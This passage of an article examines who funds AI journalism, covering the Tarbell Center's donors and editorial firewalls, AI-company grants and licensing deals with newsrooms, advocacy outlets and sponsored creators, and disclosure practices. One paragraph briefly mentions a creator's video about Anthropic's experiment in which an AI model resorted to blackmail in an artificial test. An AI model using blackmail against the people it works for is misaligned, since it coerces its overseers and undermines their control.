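Tarbell also gives reporters $1,000 to $20,000 towards individual projects, and in October 2026 it began making much larger grants to newsrooms. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that Tarbell aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000. Another $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR. The priorities for the new grants include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, reports on incidents, basic explainers, and "AI's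 transformative potential". The last of these suggests that the fund does not want only frightening stories.

### Who pays the Tarbell Center

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%). The foundation, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, manages the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1%.

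OpenAI complained to NBC about the Future of Life Institute's money, but Coefficient Giving has given about 150 times as much. Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A Tarbell fellow who investigates OpenAI is therefore funded by people who fear AI and have backed one of OpenAI's main rivals.

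Donors can reduce concern about their influence by pooling their money. The Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026) describes a Chicago fund that collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors and divided it among 12 outlets to pay for immigration reporting. Tracy Baim, who runs the organisation behind the fund, said pooling reduces the risk that people will accuse a donor of influencing coverage. Tarbell is also an intermediary between donors and newsrooms, but it depends too heavily on one donor to offer the same protection.

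Tarbell has refused money on principle. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, a platform for charitable donations. It did so because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The money was about a tenth of 1% of what Tarbell had received since 2022, and refusing money from Coefficient Giving would be far harder.

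### What a firewall can't stop

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accuses Tarbell's donors of paying to put reporters in major newsrooms, where their stories amplify the donors' fears. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* goes further and calls Tarbell a "funding pipeline that purposefully shapes" coverage.

Tarbell replies that it has an editorial firewall, a rule that those who fund journalism have no say in what is covered or how. Crosson described two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to the outlets' editors. Roose also said that Tarbell had not interfered when it worked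 with Newton's newsletter, Platformer, but Tarbell had just given Roose's own show $480,000.

The Examiner gives no example of a donor ordering, changing or stopping a story. But donors can affect coverage just by choosing which subjects to fund. AJI adopted the Institute for Nonprofit News's standard firewall policy for its newsroom, NOTUS. The policy keeps the outlet in control of its coverage but lets it accept donations to cover "particular topics".

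Tarbell also influences who gets the jobs. It sets applicants a work test and interviews them before any newsroom does, so editors choose from candidates Tarbell has already approved. It says it judges applicants on journalism and their "understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in an appeal to donors, it listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its risks as one reason newsrooms would cover AI with too little urgency, and said much of that scepticism came from not engaging with the evidence. Tarbell could therefore mistake agreement with its views for an understanding of AI, even if it tries to be fair.

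Other documents also suggest that Tarbell and its donors want more than accurate articles. Tarbell Fellowship staff wrote in a recruiting post on the Effective Altruism Forum that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Open Philanthropy listed a $575,000 grant for the fellowship under its work to build a community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks.

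None of this makes the reporting wrong. A foundation that pays for a malaria reporter presumably wants more people to care about malaria, and her articles can still be accurate. But reporters paid for by someone else affect what an outlet covers. NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the next month. An editor in that position can get an AI reporter for free but has to pay for a housing reporter, so AI may get more coverage even if the editor thinks housing matters more.

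People make the same argument about other beats. In *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat*, the Washington Free Beacon objects that the Outrider Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, supports a CNN reporter who covers them. CNN gave the same reply as Tarbell's hosts, that it keeps full editorial control.

### What evidence would settle it?

The Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It published no counts or coding rules and didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about regulation. Many of the articles it describes cover chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, or data centres' electricity use, the kinds of present harm that talk of extinction supposedly crowds out. The Dossier's figure for what Tarbell paid, more than $7,600 per article,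 doesn't show whether the articles were biased.

The evidence in Tarbell's favour is also thin. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote that fellows who had contacted him had read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He knows the field well enough to notice such errors, but he gave no count of them and was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time. Tani, who has doubts about the arrangement, credits fellows with scoops, including stories that were positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

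Nobody appears to have made a systematic comparison. Researchers could collect the fellows' stories and AI stories that other reporters wrote for the same outlets in the same months, then have coders examine them without knowing who had paid for which. They would need to measure three things:

- **Topics.** If fellows wrote about catastrophe much more often than their colleagues, the money would probably have changed what the outlet covered. That wouldn't show that the stories were inaccurate.
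- **Sources.** Coders could count how often each group quoted people from organisations that share Tarbell's donors, and whether the stories mentioned the connection. They could also check whether sceptics got a serious hearing.
- **Accuracy.** Coders could check each story against its original source, for missing qualifiers as well as plain mistakes.

The study needn't be very large. If 10% of ordinary stories and 5% of funded ones contained a serious error, researchers would need about 430 stories in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sixteen fellows, the number in the 2025 class, would produce that many in nine months if each wrote three a month.

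A difference in accuracy still wouldn't prove that the funding or training had caused it, because Tarbell may choose better reporters. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same reporters after someone else starts paying them. For example, Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* says that subscriptions to Lee's newsletter now pay the salary of Kai Williams, whom Tarbell had supported. One reporter would prove little, but other fellows have also moved into ordinary newsroom jobs.

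The money may also change very little. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Tarbell for potential donors, wasn't sure that people trying to become AI reporters needed fellowships, since he never had trouble finding AI news to read. If outlets would have hired the same people anyway, Tarbell is mainly saving publishers money.

### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI and Microsoft have committed a similar amount to local news, $28 million, but $13 million of it is credit for their own products. In 2023 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, OpenAI has since added $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* reports that the two companies gave $5 million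 in grants and $5 million in credits to a programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism.

Most of this money pays for tools rather than reporting about AI. Each of the first five newsrooms in the Lenfest programme received $500,000 to hire a specialist for two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer used AI to make its archives easier to search, and The Seattle Times planned to use it for advertising analysis and sales. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* reports that the Standard later received $150,000 for projects such as a news app and must share what it learns with other newsrooms.

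The companies have less direct influence over AI stories than Tarbell does, because they don't select or train the reporters who write them. But their support may affect the whole newsroom. A publisher that has built its archive search or sales system on OpenAI's technology has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and its editors may know that. The programmes also promote the companies' products, since journalists who learn to use them with free credits may pay for them when the credits run out.

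Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, are commercial contracts rather than gifts. Axios lets OpenAI use part of its archive in return for some AI tools and help paying for new local editions, including in Pittsburgh and Kansas City. A publisher that wants its contract renewed has a reason to stay on good terms with the AI company. By contrast, The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI over copyright, and they might benefit if the public came to distrust the company.

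Critics of Tarbell should be careful about inferring bias from such interests alone. The same reasoning could be used to argue that Axios, which has OpenAI funding, was attacking OpenAI's rival when it reported in September that Anthropic insiders feared AI could kill all humans. There is no evidence for that, and Axios says it has editorial independence, just as Tarbell's host newsrooms do.

The closest corporate equivalent to Tarbell's grant to *Machine Gods* is Google's sponsorship of Semafor's AI show, *Future Proof*. TheWrap's *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast* reports that Google Workspace with Gemini is the only sponsor of the show's first season. Semafor also published Tani's warning that editors should think twice about reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. Google has a commercial interest in how people see AI,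 so Semafor's editors should be similarly cautious about this sponsorship.

Researchers could test the effect of company money by comparing how outlets covered OpenAI before and after signing a deal with it, using outlets that signed none as a comparison group. They would have to look for missing stories as well as friendly ones, because a newsroom that decides not to investigate a business partner produces no article to analyze.

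### Advocates who do their own publishing

Some campaigners now publish their own AI news. In May 2026, members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's communications team launched a newsroom called AI StopWatch. Mitch Howe, one of its staff, says it aims to help people outside the industry keep up with AI so that they feel able to speak up against the race to superintelligence. It usually publishes two to five posts a day and turns them into an email digest and a short podcast.

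Howe complains that stories in the ordinary press rest on incompatible assumptions. On the same day, he writes, readers can find one article in which AI takes every job and another in which it is a useless scam. He and his colleagues collected roughly 3,400 articles, videos and other items in six months and used the AI model Claude to identify the assumptions behind each one. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, they saw a small rise in items that treated AI as an existential risk, but these were soon outnumbered by items dismissing that risk as fearmongering or marketing. The finding is only suggestive, because Howe himself calls the method crude and it was designed by people who already hold a firm view of AI.

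AI StopWatch openly takes a side. Its tagline is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", a claim that a news reporter would have to attribute to someone. Howe says the team tries to point out bad arguments and weak evidence, including on its own side. But there is no firewall between advocacy and editing, because the same people do both. The site also pays guest writers and looks for ones who understand its "frame and voice".

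Other groups pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. One video from its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

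A sponsored creator doesn't necessarily share the sponsor's beliefs. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. Some other arrangements do set conditions on subject matter. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators in California, required 60% of their content during the programme to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as extinction. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

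Creators face the same temptation to sensationalize as headline writers, often without an editor. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said at the Frame Fellowship's closing event that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. It reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The detail may have been accurate, but the new title made an artificial test sound even more like a crime.

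### What the audience is told

| Who pays | What the money buys | Who controls the content | How the audience can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | Reporters' salaries, reporting costs, teams and shows | The newsroom | Tarbell names larger donors and asks newsrooms to disclose its support |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, through nonprofits | Mostly tools and technical staff | The newsroom | Public announcements, and any notes the newsroom adds to its stories |
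| AI companies, through licences | Use of a publisher's articles | The publisher | Notes on some stories about the company |
| Google, as a sponsor | A season of an AI show | Semafor | Semafor names the sponsor |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI StopWatch | The institute's own staff | The site states its position openly |
| ControlAI | Videos by established creators | Depends on the agreement | A sponsorship notice, if the creator includes one |

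A newsroom has a reason not to advertise a grant, because readers may trust the story less. Briceno (2026), in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, reported for Fox News that TIME and The Verge were not telling readers about Tarbell's support. Tarbell only asks its partners to disclose the money, but it could make disclosure a condition of every placement and grant without gaining any power over the reporting.

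Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000. The nonprofit Citizens Count sets a $5,000 threshold in its *Donor transparency policy*, but a lower threshold would tell readers little more about Tarbell, since nearly all its money comes from a few very large donors. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder in its *Editorial standards and ethics*, promises to disclose the connection in stories about its funders, and bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover. It also states its view that transformative AI may be close and could pose serious risks.

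Disclosure of company money can fail when one outlet republishes another's work. The Washington Post article about ControlAI that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished mentions the Post's content partnership with OpenAI. It doesn't mention that the Inquirer belongs to the Lenfest programme, which OpenAI helps to fund.

Even a prompt disclosure can leave out the most useful fact, which is where the grant-maker gets its own money. Some grant-funded stories carry a note that the story "was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism", which means little to readers who haven't heard of Tarbell. When the story is about OpenAI or Anthropic, an editor could add that Tarbell's largest funder manages the fortune of an early investor in Anthropic.
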